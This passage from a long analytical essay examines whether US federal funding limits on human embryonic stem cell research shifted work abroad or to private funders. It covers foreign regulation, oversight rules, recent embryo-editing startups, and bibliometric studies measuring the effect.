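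After Obama lifted the federal cut-off, a separate state programme was harder to justify. Massachusetts had paid for a bank of stem cell lines at its public medical school, partly to store and distribute cells that federal money could not support. The bank closed three years after Obama's order. California's programme lasted because it had come to serve other purposes. The state's 2020 ballot measure set aside $1.5 billion for brain diseases, and its supporters campaigned mostly on treatments.

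### What other countries offered

In 2001 Britain extended its licensing law to allow embryo research aimed at treating serious disease. Researchers could use spare embryos or create new ones, including by cloning, and could seek public money. They needed approval from a local ethics committee and then a licence from the national regulator. Russo reports that the regulator inspected laboratories every year to account for each embryo. Britain opened a national stem cell bank in 2004.

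Israeli scientists were involved from the start, since a doctor from Haifa co-authored Thomson's paper. They could derive stem cell lines from spare frozen embryos, and families often donated embryos that had tested positive for a genetic disease. Israel did not then allow women to donate eggs for research, so cloning was nearly impossible there.

Singapore made the most deliberate effort to attract the work. It opened Biopolis, a government-built research complex, in 2003 and recruited scientists from abroad. Its rules permitted research on spare embryos and, case by case, cloning for research, while anyone who tried to clone a baby faced ten years in prison. But public support did not guarantee that the industry would be profitable. ES Cell International, the company at the centre of Singapore's effort, gave up developing stem cell treatments in 2007 because investors saw little prospect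 of a return.

In December 2003, China's government issued guidelines allowing research on spare and cloned embryos up to 14 days. Several of China's leading stem cell scientists had trained in the United States. Sheng Huizhen, who reported making hybrid embryos from human cells and rabbit eggs in 2003, had spent about a decade at NIH. But Sheng returned to Shanghai in 1999, before Bush's policy, so the policy cannot explain Sheng's return.

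South Korea's apparent lead was based on fabricated results. Hwang Woo-suk, a scientist at Seoul National University with generous government support, reported the first stem cells from a cloned human embryo in 2004 and 11 lines matched to individual patients in 2005. An American, Gerald Schatten of the University of Pittsburgh, co-authored the second paper. In October 2005 Hwang opened a centre to supply such cells to the world, with plans for a branch in California. Within three months the university had found that the patient-matched lines did not exist. The 2004 paper was also fabricated, so for nearly two years Americans had cited false results as evidence that their country was falling behind.

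### Did the scientists themselves leave?

Only a few prominent American scientists moved abroad. The best known, Pedersen, left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001, saying he wanted to study human embryonic stem cells with public support. Uncertainty about the rules was enough to make him leave. He announced the move in July, before Bush's speech, when the Clinton guidelines were on hold and nobody knew what would replace them.

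Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, a married couple who studied cancer genes in mice, left the US National Cancer Institute for Singapore in 2006. They had turned down Stanford, partly because they expected more freedom and steadier funding in Singapore. They moved to Houston five years later.

Working with a foreign partner was easier than emigrating. The earlier studies by Furman's and Vakili's groups found that American scientists did more of their work with people abroad. A collaborator in Israel or Britain could derive a cell line under local rules while the American partner analysed the results at home. The American kept the same job, staff and laboratory, which may be why so few left.

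People in other countries also worried about losing scientists to the United States. Alan Trounson, a leading stem cell scientist in Melbourne, told Russo in 2005 that California's money would draw away Australian talent. Two years later he accepted the job of running CIRM. In Germany, where the law forbade deriving new lines and allowed scientists to import only those made before 2002, Oliver Brüstle said he thought about leaving every day, but he stayed in Bonn. Germany's contributions to the European research budget helped pay for stem cell work abroad that would have been a crime in Germany.

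Sometimes foreign money came to scientists in the United States instead. In 2017 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon reported correcting a heart-disease mutation in human embryos. NIH could not fund the work, and the money came from the university, private foundations, a South Korean government institute and the city of Shenzhen.

### Who checked the work?

Federally funded research on people needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether the risks are reasonable and the participants have given informed consent. Many universities send all their research on people to an IRB, whoever funds it. Private fertility clinics had no general duty to do so. Boonstra reports that supporters of federal funding feared clinics might exploit infertile couples, sell embryos or use them without consent.

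In 1995 the public learned that doctors at a fertility centre at the University of California, Irvine, had taken eggs and embryos from patients without permission and given them to other women. The university had review boards and plenty of federal grants, but neither prevented the thefts.

Clinics could also easily blur the line between treatment and experiment. In the late 1990s, doctors at a New Jersey hospital tried to help infertile women by injecting their eggs with material from a younger donor's egg. More than a dozen babies were born, and at least two carried small amounts of DNA from a second woman. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told clinics they would need its permission to continue. The only federal law specifically about IVF clinics, passed in 1992, requires them to report their success rates, and the main penalty for not reporting is that the government publishes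 the clinic's name.

Oversight of privately funded stem cell research was stronger, though at first it depended on the funders and universities. The University of Wisconsin's review board approved the use of donated embryos in Thomson's work. Geron set up an ethics advisory board in 1998. The board's members published their conclusions, but Geron had chosen the members and could ignore their advice.

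In April 2005 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, issued guidelines for everyone working with human embryonic stem cells. They recommended that each institution set up a committee to review the research, that scientists grow no embryo beyond 14 days, and that nobody pay women for eggs beyond their expenses. The guidelines were voluntary, but many universities adopted them, in part because they had no federal rules to follow for cell lines outside Bush's list and wanted to reassure the public.

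California made similar rules binding. Lomax, Hall and Lo (2007), in *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research*, describe how CIRM adopted the National Academies' guidelines as interim rules, held eight public meetings and brought permanent regulations into force in November 2006. All three were involved in writing them, so their account is a sympathetic one. The regulations required:

- a special committee at each institution to approve any work with eggs or embryos, or any attempt to derive a new line;
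- a record of every donated egg and embryo;
- evidence that egg donors understood eight important facts about the research, in addition to a signed consent form;
- free treatment for direct medical complications of donating eggs;
- a doctor to collect the eggs who was not leading the research and had no financial interest in it.

CIRM could investigate violations and penalise them. Some of these protections went further than NIH's usual requirements, since American research sponsors generally do not have to pay for injuries. Lomax and colleagues cite the Hwang scandal as one reason for the attention to egg donors. Hwang's team had paid some women, obtained eggs from junior members of the laboratory and failed to tell donors enough about the risks.

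The regulations were a condition of funding, so a Californian company using its own money could have ignored them. In 2006 the state legislature closed most of that gap by requiring committee approval for all human embryonic stem cell research in California, whoever paid for it. In states without such a law, a company could still decide whether to have its research reviewed.

Harvard's scientists could not use donations to buy eggs in Massachusetts, but researchers could pay for them in New York, a few hours away. In 2009 New York's stem cell board allowed grantees to pay women up to $10,000 for their eggs, the first time a state had permitted this with public research money. Scientists at a private New York foundation, who had also raised their own funds, then obtained hundreds of eggs from paid donors and in 2011 used them to make stem cells with an extra set of chromosomes.

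International scientific societies could only offer advice. *Stem Cell Research Funding Policies and Dynamic Innovation* (Lévesque, Kim and colleagues, 2014) describes their influence as "legitimacy pressures", because nobody has to follow their guidelines. A guideline becomes binding on grantees when a funder writes it into its grant terms, as CIRM did.

Federal approval did not guarantee better ethics. In 2008 Robert Streiffer, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, examined the consent forms for the stem cell lines on Bush's list and found serious defects in several. Some donors were not told that the cells might live indefinitely or that other laboratories would share them. Lines derived under California's later rules had better documented origins than some that federal grantees could use.

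### Embryo-editing companies in 2025 and 2026

The newest private money is going into editing the DNA of embryos, with the eventual aim of preventing inherited disease in children. NIH cannot fund this research. Alexander and Swetlitz (2025), in *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push*, explain that privately funded scientists may edit embryos in an American laboratory. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would require the FDA's permission, which a rider on the agency's budget bars it from giving. Private funding let clinics bypass the empty Ethics Advisory Board in the 1980s, but it does not exempt anyone from this rule.

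Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised the most. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, said in 2025 that it had almost $30 million in private funding, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Fortune (2025)). Other reports also name Altman as an investor. Preventive says it will first establish whether editing is safe.

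Two competitors have closed. Bootstrap Bio, in California, stopped work in late 2025 because it could not raise more money. Its founder, Chase Denecke, said few venture capitalists understood the technology or how it would make a profit, according to *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a *Financial Times* report. An investor quoted in the same article was staying away for ethical reasons. So although a handful of very rich people can launch a company in this field, they have not created a dependable supply of capital.

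The other, Manhattan Genomics in New York, closed after its founders fell out, and it returned its remaining capital to investors. Undark (2026) dates the shutdown to March 2026, but *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that work had stopped at the end of 2025. That article comes from the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes editing embryos for reproduction. One of the founders, Cathy Tie, launched a successor, Origin Genomics, in March 2026.

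All three of the companies that planned to edit embryos in 2025 had some connection with places outside the United States:

- Bootstrap Bio had told investors that it might begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. Alexander and Swetlitz could not establish whether that plan referred to embryos or to the company's earlier idea of editing adults.
- Manhattan Genomics' founders disagreed over a separate entity that Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands. The reports do not show that anyone planned to edit embryos there.
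- Preventive was considering other jurisdictions for its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, according to Katherine Long, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who spoke on KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*. Long said that embryo editing is legal there. The *Journal* also reported that executives had privately mentioned a couple interested in taking part, which Harrington called inaccurate.

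Origin Genomics, by contrast, has promised to work only in the United States and under an independent institutional review board. A company normally hires and pays such a board itself. Origin also hopes to offer a treatment that replaces faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, if American law changes to allow it. Tie has pointed to state "right to try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a possible route, but a state law cannot lift the federal restriction.

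An American doctor has already taken a related procedure abroad. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, used a donor's mitochondria to help a Jordanian couple avoid passing on a fatal disease. His team prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where Zhang said there were "no rules". The baby was born in April 2016. The following year the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure in the United States and objected to the export of the embryo.

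## Did US stem cell research fall, or did it move?

Individual cases show that stem cell work could get around the federal rules, but not how much of it did. To measure that, researchers have counted the field's published papers, which list their authors' institutions and so show where the work was done. These counts leave out work that companies don't publish, and they lag the research by some months.

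The studies reached conflicting results, even though they drew on much the same scientific literature. The researchers disagreed about which papers belonged to the field and what to compare American output with.

### Early signs of a gap

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, searched for papers on human embryonic stem cells published between November 1998 and the end of 2004. They found 1,392, but only 132 reported experiments that used the cells or derived new ones. After 2002, American laboratories published fewer of these papers than foreign laboratories did. Among 108 papers from 2002 to 2004 that they sorted by journal, 32 had only American authors, 53 only foreign authors and 23 both.

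That gap is between the US and all other countries combined, so its size is hard to interpret. Many American institutions were still entering the field, with 21 publishing their first hESC paper in 2004, compared with 29 institutions elsewhere. American papers also tended to appear in more influential journals. The gap might have come from Bush's policy or from other countries spending more on biology in general.

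To separate these explanations, Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research Related to Human Embryonic Stem Cells*, compared the field with RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off individual genes. American scientists reported RNAi in 1998, the same year as Thomson's stem cells, and it spread quickly, but no president restricted its funding. Levine collected every research paper up to 2006 that cited either Thomson's paper or the first RNAi paper. Americans had written 36% of the stem cell group and 47% of the RNAi group, as well as 46% of a much larger group of papers citing 50 other influential articles from 1998.

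Japan and France had low shares of both stem cell and RNAi papers, which suggests they were generally weak at adopting new techniques. The US had a low share only in stem cells, so the cause was probably specific to that field. But Levine combined all the papers from 1998 to 2006, so the total does not show whether the American share was already low before August 2001. Levine also suggested that some American work had moved into companies, whose scientists have less reason to publish, so some of the missing research may have been done but not published.

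### Comparing two gaps

A before-and-after comparison can deal with the timing problem. Suppose American laboratories publish 100 papers a year in some field before a rule and 120 after it, while foreign laboratories go from 100 to 200. American output has then fallen from 100% of foreign output to 60%, although the rule would look harmless from the American count alone.

Some of that drop might have happened anyway, because science was spreading to more countries. To allow for this, a researcher picks a second field that the rule did not affect. If American output there dropped from 100% of foreign output to 80%, then 80% is the best guess at what would have happened in the first field without the rule. The actual figure of 60% is a quarter lower than that, so the estimated effect of the rule is a 25% shortfall. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

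The estimate is reliable only if the rule did not affect the second field, even indirectly, and the two fields were following the same trend before the rule.

Furman and colleagues applied the method to Bush's policy. They took 16 core hESC papers from an NIH report of June 2001 and counted how many US and foreign papers cited them each year. They did the same for 51 core RNAi papers. Scientists who build on a technique normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations roughly measure follow-up research.

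American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002–03 and 29% below it in 2004–07. The low point came in 2003. By 2007 the study's estimated shortfall was 21%, with a margin of error running from about 48% below the expected level to 20% above it. The 2007 shortfall could therefore be due to chance, but a gap may also have remained.

The fall in 2001 is hard to attribute to Bush's policy, which he announced only in August. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach print, so most papers published that year came from work that began before anyone knew the terms. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when nobody knew whether the Clinton guidelines would survive. This is plausible, but the election was settled only in December 2000, which left little time for hesitant scientists to affect the number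 of papers. They also estimate that American output was 36% below the expected level in 1999, though that estimate was very imprecise and the one for 2000 was close to normal. Some of the early shortfall may therefore have had another cause.

American laboratories had no federal hESC grants to lose in 2001, so the study measured how far their hESC research fell behind RNAi research, which NIH was free to fund. That shortfall can include projects that nobody started as well as projects that stopped.

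The shortfall averaged about 33% at 25 leading American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while the others were still behind in 2007. Papers by purely American teams fell much more than papers with foreign co-authors, which dipped only in 2001. Furman and colleagues conclude that well-connected scientists found private money or foreign partners. Their data do not record who paid for each paper, so the claim about private money rests on interviews and examples such as Harvard.

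### Counting the papers directly

Löser, Schirm and colleagues (2010), a group led from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, doubted that citations were a good guide to the field. For *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research*, they checked nearly 6,000 search results by hand and kept only papers that reported experiments on the cells. They found 989 published by the end of 2008. American groups had led 41% of these, and British groups, who came second, had led under 10%.

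Two years later the group, Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), put the American share at 41.2% for 2002–06 and 41.6% for 2007–11 in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*. They concluded that their data refuted the idea of an American decline. They were replying in part to DeRouen and colleagues (2012), who argued in *The race is on* that American publication had slowed between 2008 and 2010 while foreign laboratories sped up. The two groups collected similar numbers of papers but used different rules for including them.

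A steady US share is weaker evidence than Löser's group suggests, because we don't know what the share would have been without the policy. The group counted 14 American papers and 17 foreign ones for 2003. If American output was 60% below its potential that year, as Furman's estimate implies, Americans would otherwise have published 35 papers, or about two-thirds of the total. That share is high but plausible, since Americans wrote two-thirds of the papers on reprogrammed human cells in 2008, when that field was new and nobody restricted it, and still wrote nearly half in 2011.

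Vakili and colleagues did use comparison fields. They identified 1,847 hESC papers from 1999 to 2010 and credited each one to every country with an author on it. The American share was 34%, the same as for RNAi and higher than the 29% for other stem cell research. They based their finding of no significant overall effect on this comparison.

The countries that lost ground were those with legal or cultural constraints on the research itself, such as Germany and Italy. They had 11% of hESC papers but 28% of other stem cell papers. Countries with more permissive rules had 54% of hESC papers and 43% of the others. This suggests that constraints on the research itself reduced output far more than US limits on federal funding did. The grouping involved some judgement, however. Vakili and colleagues count Japan as constrained, while *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic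 Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) counts it as permissive.

Moon and Cho found 993 hESC papers from 1998 to 2008. The American share of papers in this restricted field rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–08, while the American share of RNAi papers fell from 47% to 34%.

### Why the answers differ

| Study | What it counted | American result |
|---|---|---|
| Levine | 1,112 papers citing Thomson's, to 2006 | 36%, against 47% for RNAi |
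| Furman and colleagues | Citations to 16 core papers, to 2007 | 59% below the expected level in 2002–03, then 29% |
| Moon and Cho | 993 papers from a keyword search, 1998–2008 | Share rose while the RNAi share fell |
| Löser and colleagues | 2,165 papers reporting experiments, 2002–11 | Steady at about 41% |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1,847 papers, 1999–2010 | 34%, the same as for RNAi |

The studies that found a shortfall used citations to define the field, while those that found none searched for hESC papers directly. The 16 core papers in Furman's study had drawn about 5,000 citations by 2007, yet Löser's group found fewer than 1,000 papers reporting hESC experiments by the end of 2008. Even though some papers cited several of the 16, much of what Furman's group counted must have been reviews, or research that drew on stem cell findings without using the cells. The citation method also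 misses some hESC experiments, because many later papers do not cite Thomson.

The broader definition has the advantage of supplying enough early papers to establish a starting point. Moon and Cho found only 14 American hESC papers for 1998–2001, and the rise they report in the American share depends on that small base. Furman's group had hundreds of early American papers.

The choice of period also matters. According to Vakili and colleagues, researchers worldwide published only 42 hESC papers in the five years after Thomson's. If American laboratories had written none of those 42, the total for 1999–2010 would hardly have changed. A severe shortfall in 2002–03 could therefore have no visible effect over the decade, so the studies by Furman's and Vakili's groups contradict each other less than their headlines suggest.

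The size of the shortfall also depends on the comparison field. When Furman's group replaced RNAi with papers printed next to the core papers in the same journals, the shortfall was 46% in 2002–03 and 22% in 2004–07. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells, the shortfall was 36% in 2002–03 and disappeared in 2004–07.

Furman and colleagues distrust that last comparison because scientists who gave up on human embryonic cells could easily switch to mouse cells. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the hESC shortfall look larger, and the estimate was smaller. The dispute may have discouraged American stem cell research of every kind, which would hide part of the effect. Or the US may have been losing ground in stem cells for unrelated reasons, in which case the RNAi comparison overstates the policy's effect.

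Löser's group objects to the comparison with RNAi because any competent molecular biology laboratory could take up RNAi, while hESC work required scarce cells and people trained to keep them alive. The method compares American laboratories with foreign ones, so this difference matters only if it slowed one more than the other. It would have slowed American laboratories more if most of the few groups with the right skills were abroad, and several were, in Israel, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

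Finally, if Germany and Japan publish less, the American share rises even if American laboratories publish no more. With the constrained countries removed from Vakili's totals, the US has about 39% of the remaining hESC papers, close to its 40% share of other stem cell papers but well below its 48% share of RNAi papers.

### Derivation

National totals could also hide a fall in the work the rules were mainly aimed at. Moon and Cho sorted the papers in their study by keyword into derivation, differentiation (turning stem cells into specialised ones) and medical applications. The American share of derivation papers fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 13.9% in 2002–05, then recovered to 27.3% in 2006–08. The American share of differentiation papers, the largest group, rose throughout.

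The derivation figures rest on very few papers. Only 94 of the 993 papers concerned derivation, and Americans took part in two of them in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third. If one of those first two papers had lacked an American author, the starting share would have been about 14% and the share would not have fallen. The keywords included "nuclear transfer techniques" and "clone cells", so the derivation papers may also include a good deal of cloning research.

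A comparison within 2002–05 is more convincing, because it does not depend on the starting share. Americans accounted for about 30% of all hESC work in those years. At that rate they would have contributed to about 11 derivation papers, but they contributed to five. Moon and Cho calculate that a shortfall this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

The Dickey-Wicker Amendment cut off federal money for deriving stem cell lines in 1996, before the Bush policy they blame for it. Bush's policy more likely reduced demand for new lines, because researchers with federal grants could not use them.

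Vakili and colleagues accept that derivation suffered but point out that it made up less than a tenth of hESC papers, so the decline barely affected the total. But derivation is what matters most to someone who objects to destroying embryos, and foreign laboratories were expanding it. In 2002–05, seven permissive countries' share of derivation papers was 17.8 percentage points higher than their share of hESC research overall.

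### Papers with foreign partners

Joint papers are the most direct sign of work crossing borders. Moon and Cho found that 26 of the 37 American derivation papers (70%) had a foreign co-author, compared with 37% of American differentiation papers and 23% of RNAi papers. Vakili and colleagues found that American hESC scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones. The ratio was 1.5 in other stem cell research and RNAi.

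These patterns fit the idea that Americans used foreign partners to get around the rules, but joint papers were becoming more common anyway. In *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*, Luo and Matthews (2013) found that, among more than 2,800 papers on all kinds of stem cells, the share with international collaborators grew from 21% in 2000 to 36% in 2010.

Luo, Flynn and colleagues (2011) concluded in *International Stem Cell Collaboration* that policy had made no difference. In 2008, 27% of American stem cell papers had foreign co-authors, compared with 30% across all American science, and the main partners were the usual ones, such as Germany and Britain. But their data covered all stem cell research, most of which was never subject to the 2001 policy, so an effect confined to embryonic cells would have been hard to see.

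Even the rate of collaboration is uncertain. Löser and colleagues found that 22% of American hESC papers had foreign co-authors, Vakili and colleagues found almost 30%, and Moon and Cho found 41%. The estimates differ partly because Löser's group assigned each paper to the country of its lead contact, so a joint paper led from Israel did not count as American. Joint papers are also ambiguous evidence of leakage, because the foreign partner may have taken over work that the American could not do at home, or the two may simply have wanted to work together.

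### Companies

Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, looked for effects on companies by using an industry database to count new cell therapy projects entering laboratory or clinical testing. In 2002, American companies started 26 projects and foreign companies started five. By 2005, the American count had fallen to ten and the foreign count had risen to 24, but American companies were ahead again in 2006.

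The loss of 16 projects in the US and the gain of 19 abroad may not be leakage, because the database covers every kind of cell therapy, including treatments made from a patient's own adult cells, which the policy did not restrict. Embryonic cells cannot have been a large part of the database, since the first clinical trial using them began only in 2010. Huang and Jong argue that the policy discouraged investors and researchers across the sector, which is possible, but they did not trace any project from one country to another. They credit state programmes for the recovery, although California's, by far the largest, was not yet funding research projects in 2006.

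Their other results are also fragile. Of the projects begun in 2001–03, 48 of the 52 American ones failed (92%), compared with 23 of the 27 foreign ones (85%). Two more foreign failures would have closed the gap, though it widens to 94% and 82% after adjustment for the type of company and project. American universities' share of cell therapy deals fell from 16% in 1998–2000 to 10% in 2001–03, but only because other organisations were making more deals. The universities made about ten in the earlier period and 11 in the later one.

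The finished version, Huang and Jong's *Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects* (2019), uses the episode to study how firms respond to scientific uncertainty. Universiteit Leiden's *How public money for science leads to new medicines* (2019), a press article about the paper, goes further by saying the research demonstrates that public funding is essential for new medicines, which one episode in one industry cannot establish.

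### What the studies can show about leakage

Comparing US output with that of other countries makes leakage hard to measure, because research that moves abroad and research that is lost can produce the same ratio. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year at home and 100 abroad. If a rule moves ten of the home papers abroad, the totals become 90 and 110. If the rule instead eliminates 18 home papers and nothing replaces them, the totals become 82 and 100. In both cases, home output is about 82% of foreign output.

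Difference-in-differences gives the same answer whether the papers move abroad or vanish. If they move, the leakage rate is 1 and the world loses no papers, but if they vanish, the leakage rate is 0 and the world loses 18. A comparison field such as RNAi cannot distinguish the two cases, because it only indicates what the ratio of home to foreign output would have been without the rule.

The true loss at home depends on how much leaked. If home and foreign output start out equal, then:

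share of home output lost = measured shortfall ÷ (1 + leakage rate × (1 − measured shortfall))

American and foreign citations to the core hESC papers were roughly equal in 1998–2000, so the formula suits Furman's study fairly well. The measured shortfall for 2002–03 was 59%. If none of the missing US research moved abroad, the US lost 59% of its expected output and the world lost about 30%. If all of it moved abroad, the US lost about 42% and the world lost nothing. For 2004–07, the US loss would be 29% if none moved and 17% if all of it did.

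Choosing between these possibilities requires evidence on whether foreign hESC research grew faster than it otherwise would have. Furman's model provides a rough estimate. Before allowing for the additional American shortfall, it puts hESC research in 2002–03 at 7% above the RNAi trend, with a margin of error running from 43% below the trend to about double it. Both no leakage and complete leakage, which would have raised foreign output by about 42%, fall well within that range.

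There are other hints that some work moved abroad. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil, where people in the field said that American reluctance had given them an opening. In Levine's data, Singapore's share of stem cell papers was almost nine times its share of papers in the general comparison group, and Israel's was more than six times. But both countries had supportive policies of their own. Furman and colleagues also note that few governments substantially changed their rules in response to Bush's.

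Leakage within the US is even harder to measure, because national comparisons count a paper from Harvard as American whoever paid for it. Some projects did move to donors or state programmes, but much of the work never left the federal system. According to Löser and colleagues, about 70% of American papers that used either of the two most popular cell lines, both eligible for federal funding under Bush's policy, had support from NIH or another government body.

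## Which features made the limits bind, and which let work leak?

The federal limits most constrained university scientists who depended on government grants and needed cells that the government would not fund research on. They barely affected fertility clinics, which had no federal grants, or the many scientists who were satisfied with the cell lines Bush had approved. These groups differed in several ways at once, and no study has cleanly separated the causes, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Some rules outside stem cell funding were much more strongly designed, and they help show what the stem cell limits lacked.

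### The funder's share of the money

A funder can withhold only the money it would otherwise have spent. Fertility clinics relied mainly on patients' fees, which the federal refusal to provide funding did not affect.

Universities were far more exposed. The federal government provided nearly two-thirds of their research budgets, according to California Healthline's *Federal Funding Rules Complicate Stem Cell Research*, a summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report. But that share can differ greatly between fields. If private money for human embryonic stem cells roughly matched public money after 2001, as Furman and colleagues estimate, the field would have kept about half its funding even if it had lost all federal support.

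The damage also depends on how much of the missing money other funders supply:

share of the field's money lost = funder's share × part that nobody replaces

If a government that provides 80% of a field's money withdraws it, and others replace a quarter of that amount, the field loses 60% of its budget. If the government had provided only 10%, the field would lose 7.5% at the same rate of replacement.

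In virology, the government was the dominant funder. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Such work is a kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The White House also asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 NIH projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

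A funding condition can hold up a prominent project for years when its usual funder has few rivals, as happened with Yoshihiro Kawaoka's research at the University of Wisconsin on how bird flu might adapt to mammals. Such research brings in no patient fees and usually yields no product to sell. Kawaoka's project stopped in 2014 and could not resume until 2019. The government lifted its funding pause in December 2017 but then required a new review of the riskiest proposals. Privately funded experiments remained legal throughout, and nobody seems to have counted how many went ahead.

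### Money that can replace it

Restricted work can move to other funders only if they offer enough money and scientists can rely on it. Douglas Kerr, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, had used mouse embryonic stem cells to restore some movement to paralysed rats. His next step was to test human cells in pigs. *Stem Cell Promise, Interrupted* (Gross, 2007) reports that Kerr planned to use lines on Bush's list until he learned they produced the nerve cells he needed much less efficiently than newer lines. Federal money could not pay for the experiment if he used the newer lines.

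Maryland had guaranteed its new stem cell fund for only one year, and the pig experiments would cost several million dollars. Kerr worried that he would buy the animals, prepare them and then run out of money. He put the project on hold before the 2006 elections, hoping for a friendlier Congress, and asked charities for help in the meantime. Maryland did keep its fund going, but Kerr could not have known that it would.

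Johns Hopkins is a leading American medical university, so working at a prestigious one did not guarantee a replacement for federal money. Prestige probably helped, since the leading universities recovered faster than the others after 2003. But they also had more foreign contacts, better equipment and more administrators, any of which might explain part of their recovery.

### The cost of keeping restricted work apart

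Scientists with both federal and private money had to keep the two apart, but NIH told them on 29 March 2002 that they could do this through bookkeeping, according to Brickley's *US stem cell rules clarified*. Many had at first thought they needed two laboratories, and Furman and colleagues incorrectly describe separate laboratories as obligatory. A scientist could even derive a new stem cell line in an ordinary university laboratory, provided the university charged every cost of the derivation to a non-federal source, according to the guidance quoted in CBS News' *White House Clarifies Stem Cell Rules*.

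Those costs included overheads. A federal grant normally contributes to a university's buildings, electricity and administration, so accountants had to take out the share that supported ineligible work. Inside Higher Ed reported that the University of Minnesota subtracted even the cost of lighting areas where researchers studied embryonic stem cells.

Some scientists had built second laboratories before the guidance appeared, and others kept buying duplicate equipment after it. BioSpace's *Stem Cell Sticker Shock* reports complaints that laboratories were wasting millions of dollars on second sets of everything from microscopes to pencils. Staff feared a federal audit, so they put green stickers on equipment reserved for approved lines and red stickers on the rest.

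Universities had some reason to fear violating the funding limits. California Healthline reports that a violation could bring civil or criminal penalties and put a whole university's federal funding at risk. An NIH spokesman said, however, that the agency would work with scientists who mixed funds by mistake and arrange any repayment. A university with hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants might still prefer to buy a second microscope rather than risk a violation by sharing one.

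The burden of duplicating equipment varied a good deal. Minnesota duplicated little, partly because many of its stem cell scientists were new there. A newcomer who equips a laboratory with private money doesn't have to replace federally funded instruments, as an established scientist may. The burden also depended on the size of the project. A second set of equipment costing $300,000 would take up 30% of a $1 million budget but only 3% of a $10 million one.

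Some scientists changed their plans because of the trouble, even though private money was available. Fred Gage studied how stem cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute. He told Wilkie, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his work on human embryonic cells because it took time and resources from other things. Like most of the evidence on duplication, this comes from a scientist who had reason to dislike the policy. Nobody appears to have added up what the separation cost nationally.

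A government can also make separation expensive. In 1996 Congress barred legal aid organisations that take federal money from bringing class actions, and from representing many immigrants, even with private funds. The agency that distributes the money told them to set up physically separate offices for such work. Laura Abel, a lawyer for groups challenging that rule, complained in *Drawing Lines for Dollars* (2002) that the government trusted scientists to separate the funds in their accounts but made lawyers rent a second office. NIH could also have required separate buildings, and fewer scientists would then have been able to take private money for newer stem cell lines.

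### Legal uncertainty

People who cannot tell what a rule will allow next year may avoid work that is legal today. In November 2010, three months after Judge Lamberth froze new federal grants for 17 days, Levine surveyed American stem cell scientists for *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011). The scientists were more likely to report a substantial effect from the continuing uncertainty than from the brief loss of funding, according to the publisher's press release, *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011).

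The reported effects were modest. Of 370 scientists, 50 were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 were moving away from it and 44 said the uncertainty was impeding further work, according to California Healthline's *Survey: Funding Uncertainty Impeding Stem Cell Research*. The 370 included people who worked only with other cells, so the effect on those who worked with embryonic stem cells was probably larger. But the survey took place during the lawsuit, when scientists who wanted the government to win had a reason to emphasise the harm.

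A more generous policy can create uncertainty too. Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*, describe a young scientist who spent months working on a Californian grant with HUES9, a line from Douglas Melton's group at Harvard that was especially good at turning into nerve cells. She was delighted when Obama lifted the 2001 cut-off, because she expected to use her laboratory's federal money. But the donors' consent forms mentioned diabetes, so in December 2009 NIH limited federally funded work on 27 Harvard lines, including HUES9, to that disease. She told her boss that she would not take such a risk with another line, and was thinking of leaving the field.

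Owen-Smith and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have done as much damage as the restrictions. But they were arguing for more federal funding, and one scientist's story isn't enough to establish such a broad claim. The story does show why a rule can still have effects after it ends, since people who have lost months of work to one rule change may not trust the next one.

Uncertainty about what a restriction covers can also let work continue, if researchers can get a favourable answer from their funder. During the gain-of-function pause, NIH was funding coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. In 2016 the agency asked whether some planned experiments fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they did not. NIH agreed, on condition that the work stop if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

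### Inputs that are hard to replace

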